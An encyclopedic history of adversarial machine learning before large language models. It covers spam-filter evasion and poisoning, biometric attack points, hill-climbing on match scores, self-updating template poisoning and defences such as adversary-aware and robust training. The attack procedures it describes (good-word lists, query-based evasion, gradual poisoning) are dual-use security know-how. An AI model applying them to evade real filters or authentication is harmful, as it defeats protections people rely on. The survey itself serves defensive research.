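# History of adversarial machine learning taxonomies before large language models

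## What a classification of attacks on learning systems describes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack systems that learn from data, and of how to build systems that withstand those attacks. An attack taxonomy sorts the attacks by stated properties, such as when the attacker intervenes or what harm follows. Researchers began to draw up these taxonomies in the early 2000s, when the learning systems that faced real attackers were mostly spam filters, fingerprint readers and network intrusion detectors. The frameworks that governments and companies use today still contain much of this early vocabulary, sometimes with different meanings.

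### A spam filter, from training to retraining

In *A Plan for Spam*, published in August 2002, the programmer Paul Graham described a complete spam filter. The filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. It splits a message, including its headers and embedded code, into words and word-like strings, and uses only numbers attached to those strings. Measurable properties of this kind are called the classifier's features. Changes to a message that leave its features unchanged do not affect how the filter classifies it.

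During training, the program goes through two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of ordinary mail. Suppose a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones. Its spam probability is then

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

where the program caps each fraction at 1 and keeps the result between 0.01 and 0.99. The factor of 2 tilts the estimate in favour of legitimate mail. In Graham's collection the word "sex" came out at 0.97, while "though" and "tonight" counted as evidence of innocence.

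Deployment is the stage at which the trained filter meets new mail. It picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

The filter sends a message to the spam folder if P exceeds 0.9. Its decision boundary, the line or higher-dimensional surface where the classification changes, is therefore where P equals 0.9. One of Graham's examples, an unusual spam, scores 0.9027, just above the boundary. It contains "madam" and "promotion", at 0.99 each, but also innocent-looking words such as "shortest" and "sorry". Graham does not try altering the message, but by his formula, adding the word "perl" would lower P to about 0.02. "Perl" stood at 0.01 in his collection because he wrote about programming, and it would replace the weakest of the fifteen words used to calculate P.

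A classifier with two classes can err in two ways. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses "positive" to mean malicious, so a false positive is a legitimate message in the spam folder and a false negative is a spam in the inbox. On his own mail, Graham reported fewer than 5 false negatives per 1,000 spams and no false positives. A one-line rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that an earlier statistical filter, from 1998, caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham thought losing a real message was about ten times worse than seeing a spam, and he noted that people check the discarded mail less often as the filter improves.

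Graham's filter also retrains. He proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that every deletion adds to one of the two collections. When spammers replace a letter with a digit to disguise a word, the new spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the old one. But retraining also lets a spammer write part of the training data. Suppose the word "meeting" occurs 40 times in 4,000 legitimate messages and twice in 4,000 spams, which gives it a spam probability of about 0.02. If an attacker sends 400 more spams that each contain the word, and the user deletes them as spam, the probability rises to about 0.82. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) made the general point that when a system trains continuously to adapt to changing conditions, an adversary can shape how it changes, and a gradual attack may be hard to spot.

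### Data that react to the classifier

Training normally means choosing, from a family of classifiers, the function f that makes the fewest or least costly errors on known examples. This f minimises the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its true class and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. Success on known examples is a guide to success on new ones only if both come from the same distribution, an assumption called stationarity.

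Data drift even when nobody is attacking. In email, for example, people change jobs and write about new things, and legitimate shops change their newsletters. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain on recent examples. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues explained why that remedy falls short against an adversary. Methods for concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but not in ways that depend on the classifier, as a spammer's changes do. Given a classifier C and an original spam message x, the spammer looks for an altered version A(x) that C will let through. If C is replaced, the spammer picks a different A. A test of a new filter on last month's mail therefore measures its performance against spam written to beat the old one.

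In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount several examples from the history of spam. Spammers first misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the message into an attached picture, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures in random noise, like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Spammers made each of these changes to get past a particular filter, not because people wanted to buy different things.

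Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, turned the distinction into criteria. In adversarial drift, only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. The criteria fit a spammer who rewords messages to get past a finished filter. They fit the "meeting" example less well, because the harm there falls on legitimate mail that nobody has altered. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), a paper on malware detection, describes new campaigns and deliberate evasion as happening side by side. A rise in missed attacks looks the same whichever of them caused it.

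Because the attacker responds to the classifier C, and the designer chooses C, the designer has some influence over what the attacker does next, as Sethi and Kantardzic point out. Malware authors prefer small changes that take little effort and break the detector's current patterns, which makes part of the drift predictable. But the defender has to plan for the worst input an opponent could find. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use this requirement to distinguish the field from research on natural changes in data.

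### Security properties and threat models

Computer security has long classified harm by three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined them in a 2004 federal standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. In the standard, confidentiality means keeping to authorised limits on who may see information, and integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. A loss of availability means disrupted access to or use of information.

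For a classifier, an integrity violation usually means that harmful input gets through as a false negative, as when spam reaches the inbox. This stretches the federal definition, because the spammer need not have modified anything on the recipient's computer. An availability violation makes the system unusable, typically through false positives. This can also benefit a spammer, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), because a user whose filter keeps blocking real mail is likely to switch it off and will then see the advertisements.

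Confidentiality is usually called privacy in this field. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, that the term covers secrets about both the model and its training data. Graham's filter holds both in one table of word probabilities. The word "Lisp", a programming language, appeared in much of his mail and none of his spam, so it worked, he wrote, almost as a password for reaching him. Anyone who could read the table would learn how to get past the filter and a fair amount about his correspondence.

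Whether a filter is secure depends on who is attacking it, and a threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows and can do. Graham's design is strong against a bulk mailer who sends one text to a million people, because every recipient's table is different, but weak against an acquaintance who knows that the recipient writes about Lisp. A useful threat model also describes what the attacker has to preserve. Graham put the response to spam at 15 per million messages at best, so a spammer gains nothing from a disguise that spoils the sales pitch. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary leaves a message unchanged when the cost of changing it exceeds the gain from getting it through.

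Researchers must judge how much knowledge to grant the attacker. Barreno and colleagues followed common practice in security and preferred to overestimate it. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's costs and benefits, but admitted that this is unlikely in practice. Biggio and Roli defend assuming full knowledge because it gives an upper bound on the damage. That assumption is reasonable for testing a defence, but it can mislead as a forecast, because a bulk mailer cannot see the private word tables in each recipient's spam filter.

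### The questions that sort attacks

A threat model describes one attacker, whereas a taxonomy covers the range of possible attackers, classifying every attack by the same few criteria.

| Question | Common answers | With the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| At what stage? | During training (poisoning), or after deployment (evasion, and attempts to extract information) | Send mail that will end up in the training collections, or reword a spam to pass the finished filter |
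| To what end? | To violate integrity, availability or privacy | Get spam in, get real mail blocked, or learn what the recipient writes about |
| With what knowledge? | Anything from full knowledge of the model (white-box) to almost none (black-box) | Hold the whole table of word probabilities, or know only that some filter is running |
| With what access? | Control over training data, inputs or the model itself, or only the ability to send queries | Send mail, or open an account behind the same filter and watch what arrives |
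| Against which inputs? | A particular input or a few (targeted), or any of a broad class (indiscriminate) | Block one competitor's invoice, or get any spam at all through |

Not every scheme uses all five questions. The 2006 taxonomy has three axes and calls attacks on training "causative" and the rest "exploratory", while the 2025 NIST edition begins with a further question, whether the system predicts or generates. An attacker can have knowledge of a system without access to it, though the two are easily confused. Graham, for example, published his algorithm but gave no one a way to query his copy of it. Some attacks have more than one answer to a question. A backdoor is behaviour that the attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a trigger, and using one commonly requires tampering with the training data and then with an input after deployment. Deep-learning researchers later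 gave the word "targeted" another meaning, using it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong output.

### From 2001 to 2020

Theorists had considered hostile training data before any of this. Barreno and colleagues trace the idea to Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who proved in a 1993 paper that a learner which must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate an adversary only in a fraction of its training examples smaller than ε/(1 + ε). For a 1% error rate that is just under 1% of the data. Many later papers date the whole field from 2014, when work on image-recognition networks drew wide attention. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and give 2004 as the start, with experiments on fake fingerprints earlier still. The main dates are these:

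- **2001:** Ratha, Connell and Bolle list the points of attack in a biometric recognition system.
- **2002:** Matsumoto and colleagues deceive fingerprint readers with artificial fingers.
- **2004:** Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game.
- **2005:** Lowd and Meek publish "good word" attacks on spam filters.
- **2006:** Barreno and colleagues propose a taxonomy with three axes.
- **2006:** Researchers poison systems that generate signatures of computer worms.
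- **2008:** Nelson and colleagues poison the spam filter SpamBayes.
- **2010:** Barreno and colleagues publish the extended taxonomy.
- **2011:** Huang and colleagues add privacy violations to it.
- **2012:** *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* appears.
- **2013:** Biggio and colleagues evade malware detectors with gradient-based attacks.
- **2014:** Szegedy and colleagues present adversarial examples for deep networks.
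- **2014:** Fredrikson and colleagues introduce model inversion.
- **2016:** Tramèr and colleagues copy commercial models by querying them.
- **2017:** Shokri and colleagues demonstrate membership inference.
- **2017:** Gu and colleagues plant backdoors in neural networks.
- **2019:** NIST releases a draft taxonomy, and Microsoft a list of failure modes.
- **2020:** The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning publishes a risk analysis of whole systems.
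- **2020:** MITRE, Microsoft and partners release the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

The era of large language models, systems that produce text in reply to instructions in ordinary language, is best dated from late 2022. In September of that year the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for text that makes such a model follow an attacker's instructions, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. The older schemes mostly assume a system that classifies the data it receives. A chatbot receives data and commands through the same channel, and many of its possible failures are not misclassifications.

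Other dates are defensible. Researchers had already extracted memorised training text from the language model GPT-2 in 2020. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a lecture on twenty years of the field, puts the divide at 2024. That is closer to when official terminology came to include language models. The NIST edition of that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), lists "large language model" and "chatbot" among its keywords, alongside evasion and data poisoning.

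## Attack points in biometric recognition systems

The earliest scheme in this history comes from biometric recognition, which identifies people by bodily traits such as fingerprints, faces and irises, or by habits such as how they sign their names. In *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001), Ratha, Connell and Bolle of IBM looked for weak points in such systems, especially in unattended remote uses such as e-commerce, where no guard would notice a customer pressing a fake finger onto the sensor. A companion paper, *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (2001), also estimated the strength of one method of comparing fingerprints.

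### A pipeline with eight weak points

In a biometric recognition system, a sensor captures an image and a feature extractor reduces it to measurements. For a fingerprint, these are usually minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, each with a position and a direction. A matcher compares the measurements with a template, the record the system stored when the person enrolled, and produces a match score. If the score passes a threshold, the system accepts the person. Two images of one finger are never identical, because skin dries, gets cut and stretches under pressure. The matcher therefore has to tolerate differences, and an impostor can exploit that tolerance.

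The IBM model has eight attack points on this pipeline. Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006), in *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, divide them into points on components (1, 3, 5 and 6) and points on the connections between components (2, 4, 7 and 8).

1. At the sensor, the attacker presents a fake, such as a silicone finger, a face mask or a contact lens with someone else's iris pattern.
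2. Between the sensor and the feature extractor, the attacker replays a recording. A stolen image of the victim's fingerprint goes straight into the system, and nobody touches the sensor.
3. The attacker replaces the feature extractor with a Trojan horse, a malicious program posing as the real one. It might behave normally except at a set hour, when it outputs minutiae that the attacker chose in advance.
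4. Between the extractor and the matcher, the attacker swaps the genuine features for others. Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002), in *Biometrics 101*, thought this a very real threat when minutiae travel to a remote matcher.
5. A Trojan horse takes the matcher's place and returns a high score for the attacker, or a low one for somebody the attacker wants to keep out.
6. In the template database, the attacker adds, alters or removes records, for instance by deleting a known terrorist from a watch list.
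7. Between the database and the matcher, the attacker changes a template in transit. The victim's stored record stays intact, but the matcher receives the attacker's fingerprint instead.
8. The attacker overrides the final decision. In some door locks, according to Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, the sensor unit also contains the relay that opens the door, so a burglar can simply bypass the recogniser.

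A designer can use the numbered attack points to decide where to put each defence. Encryption can protect the connections, but it can't stop a fake finger, which is presented to the sensor before there are any data to encrypt. The IBM group proposed countering replayed images by having a server send the sensor a random challenge, such as a request for the values of certain pixels, which the sensor must answer from the image it has just taken.

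*Biometrics 101*, a longer report from the same group, extends the model to eleven points. The additions include the application that the recogniser protects and the enrolment centre, where a hacker colluding with a supervisor could register a false identity. Bolle and colleagues also renumbered the points, moving the database from 6 to 10 and the override from 8 to 6, so "type 6" refers to different attacks in the 2001 and 2002 versions.

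### Hill-climbing on the match score

An attacker who can insert data at point 2 or 4 still needs something to insert. In the late 1990s Soutar and colleagues suggested a way to build it from the match scores alone. The method, called hill-climbing, starts with a handful of synthetic or borrowed samples and keeps the one that scores highest against the victim's template. Write x for that sample and s(x) for its score. The attacker then repeats three steps:

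1. Make a small change to x, giving x′.
2. Submit x′ and read s(x′).
3. If s(x′) > s(x), replace x with x′; otherwise discard the change.

The attack succeeds when s(x) passes the threshold. Encrypting the stored template does not prevent it, because the attacker never reads the template. The changes must be plausible. Adler reports that altering random pixels in a face does not work. His attack on face recognition added small amounts of eigenfaces, which are standard patterns of light and dark whose weighted sums approximate real faces. Uludag and Jain attacked fingerprint matchers by moving, adding, replacing or deleting one minutia at a time.

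Martinez-Diaz and colleagues tested a version of Uludag and Jain's hill-climbing attack on 150 fingers, two from each of 75 people. One target was a prototype matcher inside a smart card. The researchers knew the template format and could read the scores, but they did not know the matching algorithm. They compared the attack with brute force, which submits other people's real fingerprints until the system wrongly accepts one. The card wrongly accepted about 0.16% of impostors, so brute force would need about 640 attempts on average. In its best configuration, hill-climbing broke 123 of the 150 accounts (82%) in fewer attempts than that, and 146 by the limit of 2,000.

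The other target, a NIST fingerprint package that runs on an ordinary computer, took more attempts to break. The hill-climbing configuration that did best early on broke 40 accounts within 1,000 attempts, the average number brute force needs against this software, and 143 within 5,000. If attempts are independent, brute force has about a 63% chance of succeeding within its average number of attempts. By that measure, hill-climbing was faster than brute force against the card but slower against the NIST software. However, hill-climbing doesn't need the collection of more than a thousand real fingerprint templates that brute force requires.

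The 82% figure probably overstates how effective the attack is. It comes from the best of several configurations tried on the same fingers, and the card matched fingerprints poorly, rejecting 17% of genuine attempts at the chosen threshold.

Soutar and colleagues had also suggested rounding the scores as a defence, so that a small improvement leaves the reported number unchanged. BioAPI, an industry specification for biometric software, adopted the advice. Adler (2004), in *Reconstruction of source images from quantized biometric match score data*, got around the rounding by dividing the face image into quarters. While adjusting one quarter, he added noise to the opposite one until the score was just below the next rounding step, so that even a small improvement would raise the reported score. Against commercial face recognition software, the attack took 135,000 comparisons and 122 minutes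 on a desktop computer. Coarser rounding still helped the defender, and at the coarsest setting the reconstructed face would not have passed a system that admits 1% of impostors. A system that reports only "match" or "no match" gives this kind of attack no score to improve.

Hill-climbing can also reveal what the victim looks like, since the final image resembles the enrolled face. Later model inversion attacks used a related method to recover faces from the outputs of trained recognition models.

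### From fake fingers to presentation attacks

An attack at point 1 requires neither access to the system's data nor knowledge of its matcher. In 2002 Matsumoto and colleagues tested gelatin fingers on 11 fingerprint systems. The systems accepted copies made with the finger owner's help in 68 to 100% of attempts, and copies made without it in more than 67%. Manufacturers said their sensors checked properties such as temperature or conductivity. But a sensor that works in both hot summers and cold winters must accept a wide range of values, and a live finger covered with a thin layer of silicone can stay within that range.

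Researchers at the time mostly called this spoofing. The 2002 article *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing Measures* lists attacks at the sensor alongside replay attacks on the data stream, much as the IBM model does. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 later introduced the term "presentation attack" for presenting anything to the capture device to interfere with the system's operation. The object used is called the "presentation attack instrument" and can be a real body part or an artificial copy.

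The newer term is broader than spoofing, because it also covers people who want the system not to recognise them. Adler points out that avoiding recognition is easier than spoofing, since the features need only change enough to confuse the software. If a surveillance system finds faces by looking for two eyes, a person can defeat it by covering one. This is a form of evasion, like rewording a spam message to get it past a filter.

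The standard also identifies other ways to attack a biometric system, but presentation attacks are now studied as a separate subject. For example, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a Europol report on fingerprint, face, iris and voice recognition that covers only attempts to fool the sensor.

### Poisoning templates that update themselves

Faces change with age, so a template made at enrolment slowly goes out of date. Adaptive systems keep the template current by updating it with each accepted sample, without a human check. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues at the University of Cagliari showed in 2012 that an attacker can exploit these updates to gradually poison the stored templates of a simple face recogniser.

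A simplified case shows how. Suppose the system represents faces as points and accepts any sample within a distance r of the template. After each acceptance it computes

new template = (1 − a) × old template + a × sample

where a is a small fraction. The attacker submits a sample at the edge of the accepted region, on the side towards the attacker's own face, and the template moves a distance of ar. If the attacker's face lies D away, the template comes within reach after (D − r)/(ar) accepted samples. With a = 0.1 and D = 3r, that is 20 samples. The attacker can then get in with no disguise. By then the template has moved 2r from the victim's face, so the system rejects the victim. Each genuine login along the way pulls the template back, which favours an attacker who works quickly.

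The Cagliari group's first demonstration, in 2012, used one template per person and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to several templates per person, other matchers and attackers with more realistic knowledge. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes an attacker who has no digital access to the sensor and knows neither the victim's template nor the decision boundary, but can still gain lasting access through the update procedure. This attack doesn't require full knowledge of the system, the most doubtful assumption in the 2012 work, but it still depends on a system that updates its templates unsupervised.

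### Sorting by location and by effect

Template poisoning is hard to place among the eight points because the attacker acts at the sensor (point 1) but damages the database (point 6) without breaking into it. It fits easily into the 2006 taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, which distinguishes attacks by their effect on learning. That taxonomy is of little use for describing an attacker who bypasses the recogniser.

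| Attack | Location in the pipeline | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gelatin finger | Sensor (1) | None; the finished system accepts a harmful input |
| Hill-climbing | Before the extractor (2) or the matcher (4) | None; the attacker uses scores to find an input that passes, and may learn the victim's features |
| Poisoning a self-updating template | Enters at the sensor (1), changes the database (6) | The system learns a false template |
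| Trojan horse in the matcher | Matcher (5) | None; the attacker replaces the program |

Sorting attacks by location shows an engineer which component to protect and what access an attacker needs. It also covers ordinary computer break-ins, which can defeat a recogniser however well it was trained. But it separates attacks that work in the same way. Soutar's hill-climbing attack submits images and counts as type 2, while Uludag and Jain's submits minutiae and counts as type 4. Both rely on the matcher revealing its score, which is easy to miss in a diagram of where attackers insert data.

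Adler's 2007 analysis also has no category for attacks that corrupt learning. It goes through kinds of harm and then components, so three attacks that would now be called poisoning appear under separate headings. Denial of service includes people enrolling many noisy samples until the system lowers its threshold, quality control includes low-quality images that make a system easier to fool, and matching includes specially made enrolments that shift a threshold calculated from all users' data.

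Sorting attacks by effect groups those cases together and connects them with the spammer who fills a training collection with misleading mail, but it leaves out the route the attacker took. An attacker might corrupt a template by deceiving the camera, bribing an enrolment clerk or editing the database, and each route calls for a different safeguard.

### Influence on machine learning research

The IBM model's influence within biometrics is easy to trace. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues, for example, cite it and use its numbering to describe their attack. Machine learning taxonomies seem to have a different source, since Biggio and Roli base their framework on the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues and its extensions. They name Matsumoto's work on fake fingers as a forerunner, but it described an attack and did not classify attacks.

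The Cagliari researchers knew both fields, and their citations suggest that biometrics took ideas about classifying attacks from machine learning. Biggio and colleagues cite the 2006 taxonomy in their paper on poisoning face templates. A year later, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) used spam filtering to introduce the arms race between attackers and designers, then applied their general framework for securing pattern recognition to the poisoning of biometric systems. These citations suggest that the machine learning taxonomy developed independently rather than borrowing from the eight-point model. The later work most similar to that model is the Berryville Institute's 2020 risk analysis, which also examines a system component by component. Engineers commonly divide systems into parts, however, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the analysis derives from the model.

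## Evading a spam filter as a formal game

By 2003 spammers were writing messages to get past statistical filters. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways to do this, adding words that the filter counts as innocent or using fewer that it counts as suspicious. Over the next eight years researchers turned this into a mathematical problem, asking how little a spammer had to change a given message to get it through, and how a designer who expects such changes should build the filter.

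### Guessing the right words

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming describes two attacks on the spam filter POPFile that he had presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that shows the sender the message has arrived when it is downloaded. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to learn which words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile. He called attacks without feedback passive and attacks with feedback active. The active attack was impractical, and a mail program that does not load remote images defeats it.

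A better choice of words can help a spammer even without feedback from the filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message for each number of added words and ran them through two filters. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", accepted as legitimate 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common English words, but none of those with 100 random dictionary words.

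The result comes from a single message. Graham-Cumming reported a further criticism, that the test emails had minimal headers even though most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. The SpamBayes developer Tony Meyer repeated the common-word test and reported in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004) that 319 of 1,000 versions got through with only 50 added words, compared with none in the original test. But his filter gave the unaltered message a spam score of 0.93, compared with 1.0 in the original test, so the added words didn't have to lower the score as much.

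Wittel and Wu also sorted spammers' tricks into an early, informal taxonomy of attacks. Tokenization attacks break up words so that the filter does not recognise them, and obfuscation hides the text with encodings or swapped letters. Weak statistical attacks add random material, while strong ones add material chosen by educated guess or from feedback. The difference between weak and strong depends largely on what the attacker knows about the filter, which later taxonomies treated as a separate dimension.

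### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues calculated the best disguise instead of searching for it by trial and error. In their game the designer chooses the classifier C, and the spammer chooses the altered version A(x) of each spam x. Legitimate mail stays as it is. The two players' expected utilities are

U_C = Σ P(x, y) [u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

U_A = Σ P(x, y) [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

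where the sums run over all messages x and true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination. The terms u_C and u_A are the payoffs from the filter's verdict. V is the designer's cost of measuring features, which is negligible for email, and W is the spammer's cost of making the changes.

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in spam and its probability in legitimate mail. These contributions, together with a term for how common spam is overall, add up to the message's log-odds. The gap is the amount by which the log-odds exceed the filter's threshold:

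gap(x) = ln [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] − ln t

The filter blocks the message if the gap is positive. The designer's payoffs determine t. In the experiments, a correct verdict scored 1 point, a missed spam message scored −1, and a blocked legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000. With a penalty of 10, t is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not.

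To get through, the spammer has to close the gap. Each possible change j lowers the log-odds by a gain gⱼ and has a cost wⱼ. Let δⱼ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is then to

minimise Σ wⱼδⱼ, subject to Σ gⱼδⱼ ≥ gap(x)

with at most one change to each feature. This is an integer program, because the spammer cannot make half a change. Dalvi and colleagues call its solution the minimum-cost camouflage. Suppose the gap is 5, and the spammer can make a change with gain 3 at cost 1, one with gain 2 at cost 1, and one with gain 5 at cost 4. The change with gain 5 would be enough alone, but the two cheap changes together also close the gap, so the cheapest escape costs 2. If getting the message delivered is worth less than 2, the spammer sends it unaltered.

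An adversary-aware filter runs this calculation backwards. For an incoming message x′, it looks for spam messages whose cheapest camouflage would be x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

A message that falls just below the threshold because of a few very innocent words now looks suspicious, since a rational spammer would have written exactly that kind of message.

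The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The simulated spammer earned 20 points for each spam delivered and lost 1 for each added word. At the lowest penalty for false positives, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spams before any tampering and all 481 once the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, with no false positives. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter 164.

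This near-complete recovery depends on the assumption of full information, including every parameter of the original filter, and on a spammer who does not expect the designer to respond. The filter was therefore tested against the exact strategy it was designed to counter.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with a spammer who built a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. When the spammer could only add words, the players never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added the most innocent words, which no longer counted as innocent after retraining. The spammer then switched to other words, the first set disappeared from spam, and those words counted as innocent again in the next model. The filter's utility alternated between two values.

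### Learning about a filter by querying it

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses but not how it weighs them. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any message, for instance to an account behind the filter, to learn whether the filter blocks it (a membership query).

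The attacker would ideally send a particular message xᵃ, the best version of the sales pitch. Any other message x has the cost

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of a(x) among the messages that the filter accepts. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can always get within some factor k of this minimum using a polynomial number of queries, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They answered the question for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is one of these.

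If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, for any ε above zero. The proof works because changing one feature is enough. Moving feature i by one unit changes the score by the size of its weight wᵢ and costs aᵢ, so the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ changes the score most per unit of cost. To find it, the attacker turns the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's verdict flips, and then narrows in on the boundary. From there the attacker moves each of the other features in turn and records how far it has to go before the verdict flips again, since a shorter distance means a larger weight.

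In a spam filter, however, a word is usually either present or absent, so the attacker cannot keep adding more of the most effective word. Lowd and Meek proved that in this case it is NP-complete even to decide whether changing a given word could ever change the verdict. If all changes count equally, an attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The procedure starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal spam. It undoes any difference that the message can pass without, and replaces any two differences with a single new one whenever the message still passes. It stops when neither step is possible.

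To see why this works, suppose the gap is 6 and the current message closes it with five changes that each contribute 1.2. If two changes could close the gap, at least one of them would have to contribute 3 or more. The attacker could replace two of the existing changes, which together contribute only 2.4, with that one, so the procedure would not have stopped yet.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and the attacker could add or remove 23,000 English words. The median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took about 261,000 queries. Attacks typically changed 14% more words than the minimum needed, and never more than 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of runs in which the attacker failed to find a first word that changed the verdict. An attacker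 who used only the 1,000 most common words needed about 25,000 queries but had to change 34 words.

### Reusable lists of good words

Even 25,000 test messages are a lot to send to disguise one spam message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of innocent words that a spammer could add to many different messages. They attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but sets its weights specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail.

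Their best passive attack added words that are much more frequent in news articles or online discussions than in spam. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers already used them so often that they had become evidence of spam. The active attacks first found a message that the filter barely classified as spam, then added one word at a time to see which words made it pass. The simpler version kept the first good words it found, while the other used extra queries to find the best ones. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

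| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best source of words | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries were reasonable for a list that gets 10 million messages through, but that 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

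A filter's accuracy on unaltered mail is a poor guide to its security. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on such mail, but active attacks needed far fewer words to evade it. This was because it had placed very large weights on some words, which an attacker could find and use.

The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Under the strongest attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After they retrained the filters with examples of the attack, both blocked about as much spam as they had before it. But they tested the retrained filters against the same word lists. A persistent spammer would query the new filter and compile a new list, so the defence works only if the designer can retrain faster than the spammer can search.

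### Building the opponent into training

A designer can also try to prepare for evasion before it happens. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier on the assumption that an opponent will delete up to K features from every message, always choosing those that contribute most to the correct verdict. They choose the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ)

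where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the true class of message xᵢ, and sᵢ is the total contribution of its K most helpful features. The constant C balances errors against the size of the weights. Without sᵢ this would be a standard support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. Suppose three words contribute 3, 1 and 1 towards the correct verdict. Deleting the strongest leaves 2, whereas deleting one of three equal contributions with the same total would leave 3.3. The method therefore favours classifiers that do not depend heavily on any one word.

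With only 50 training messages, the classifier handled deleted words better than a standard support vector machine on two email collections. On one collection, the advantage disappeared beyond about 20 deletions, where both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. The model lets the attacker delete up to K words and doesn't penalize any deletion, even one that ruins the sales pitch.

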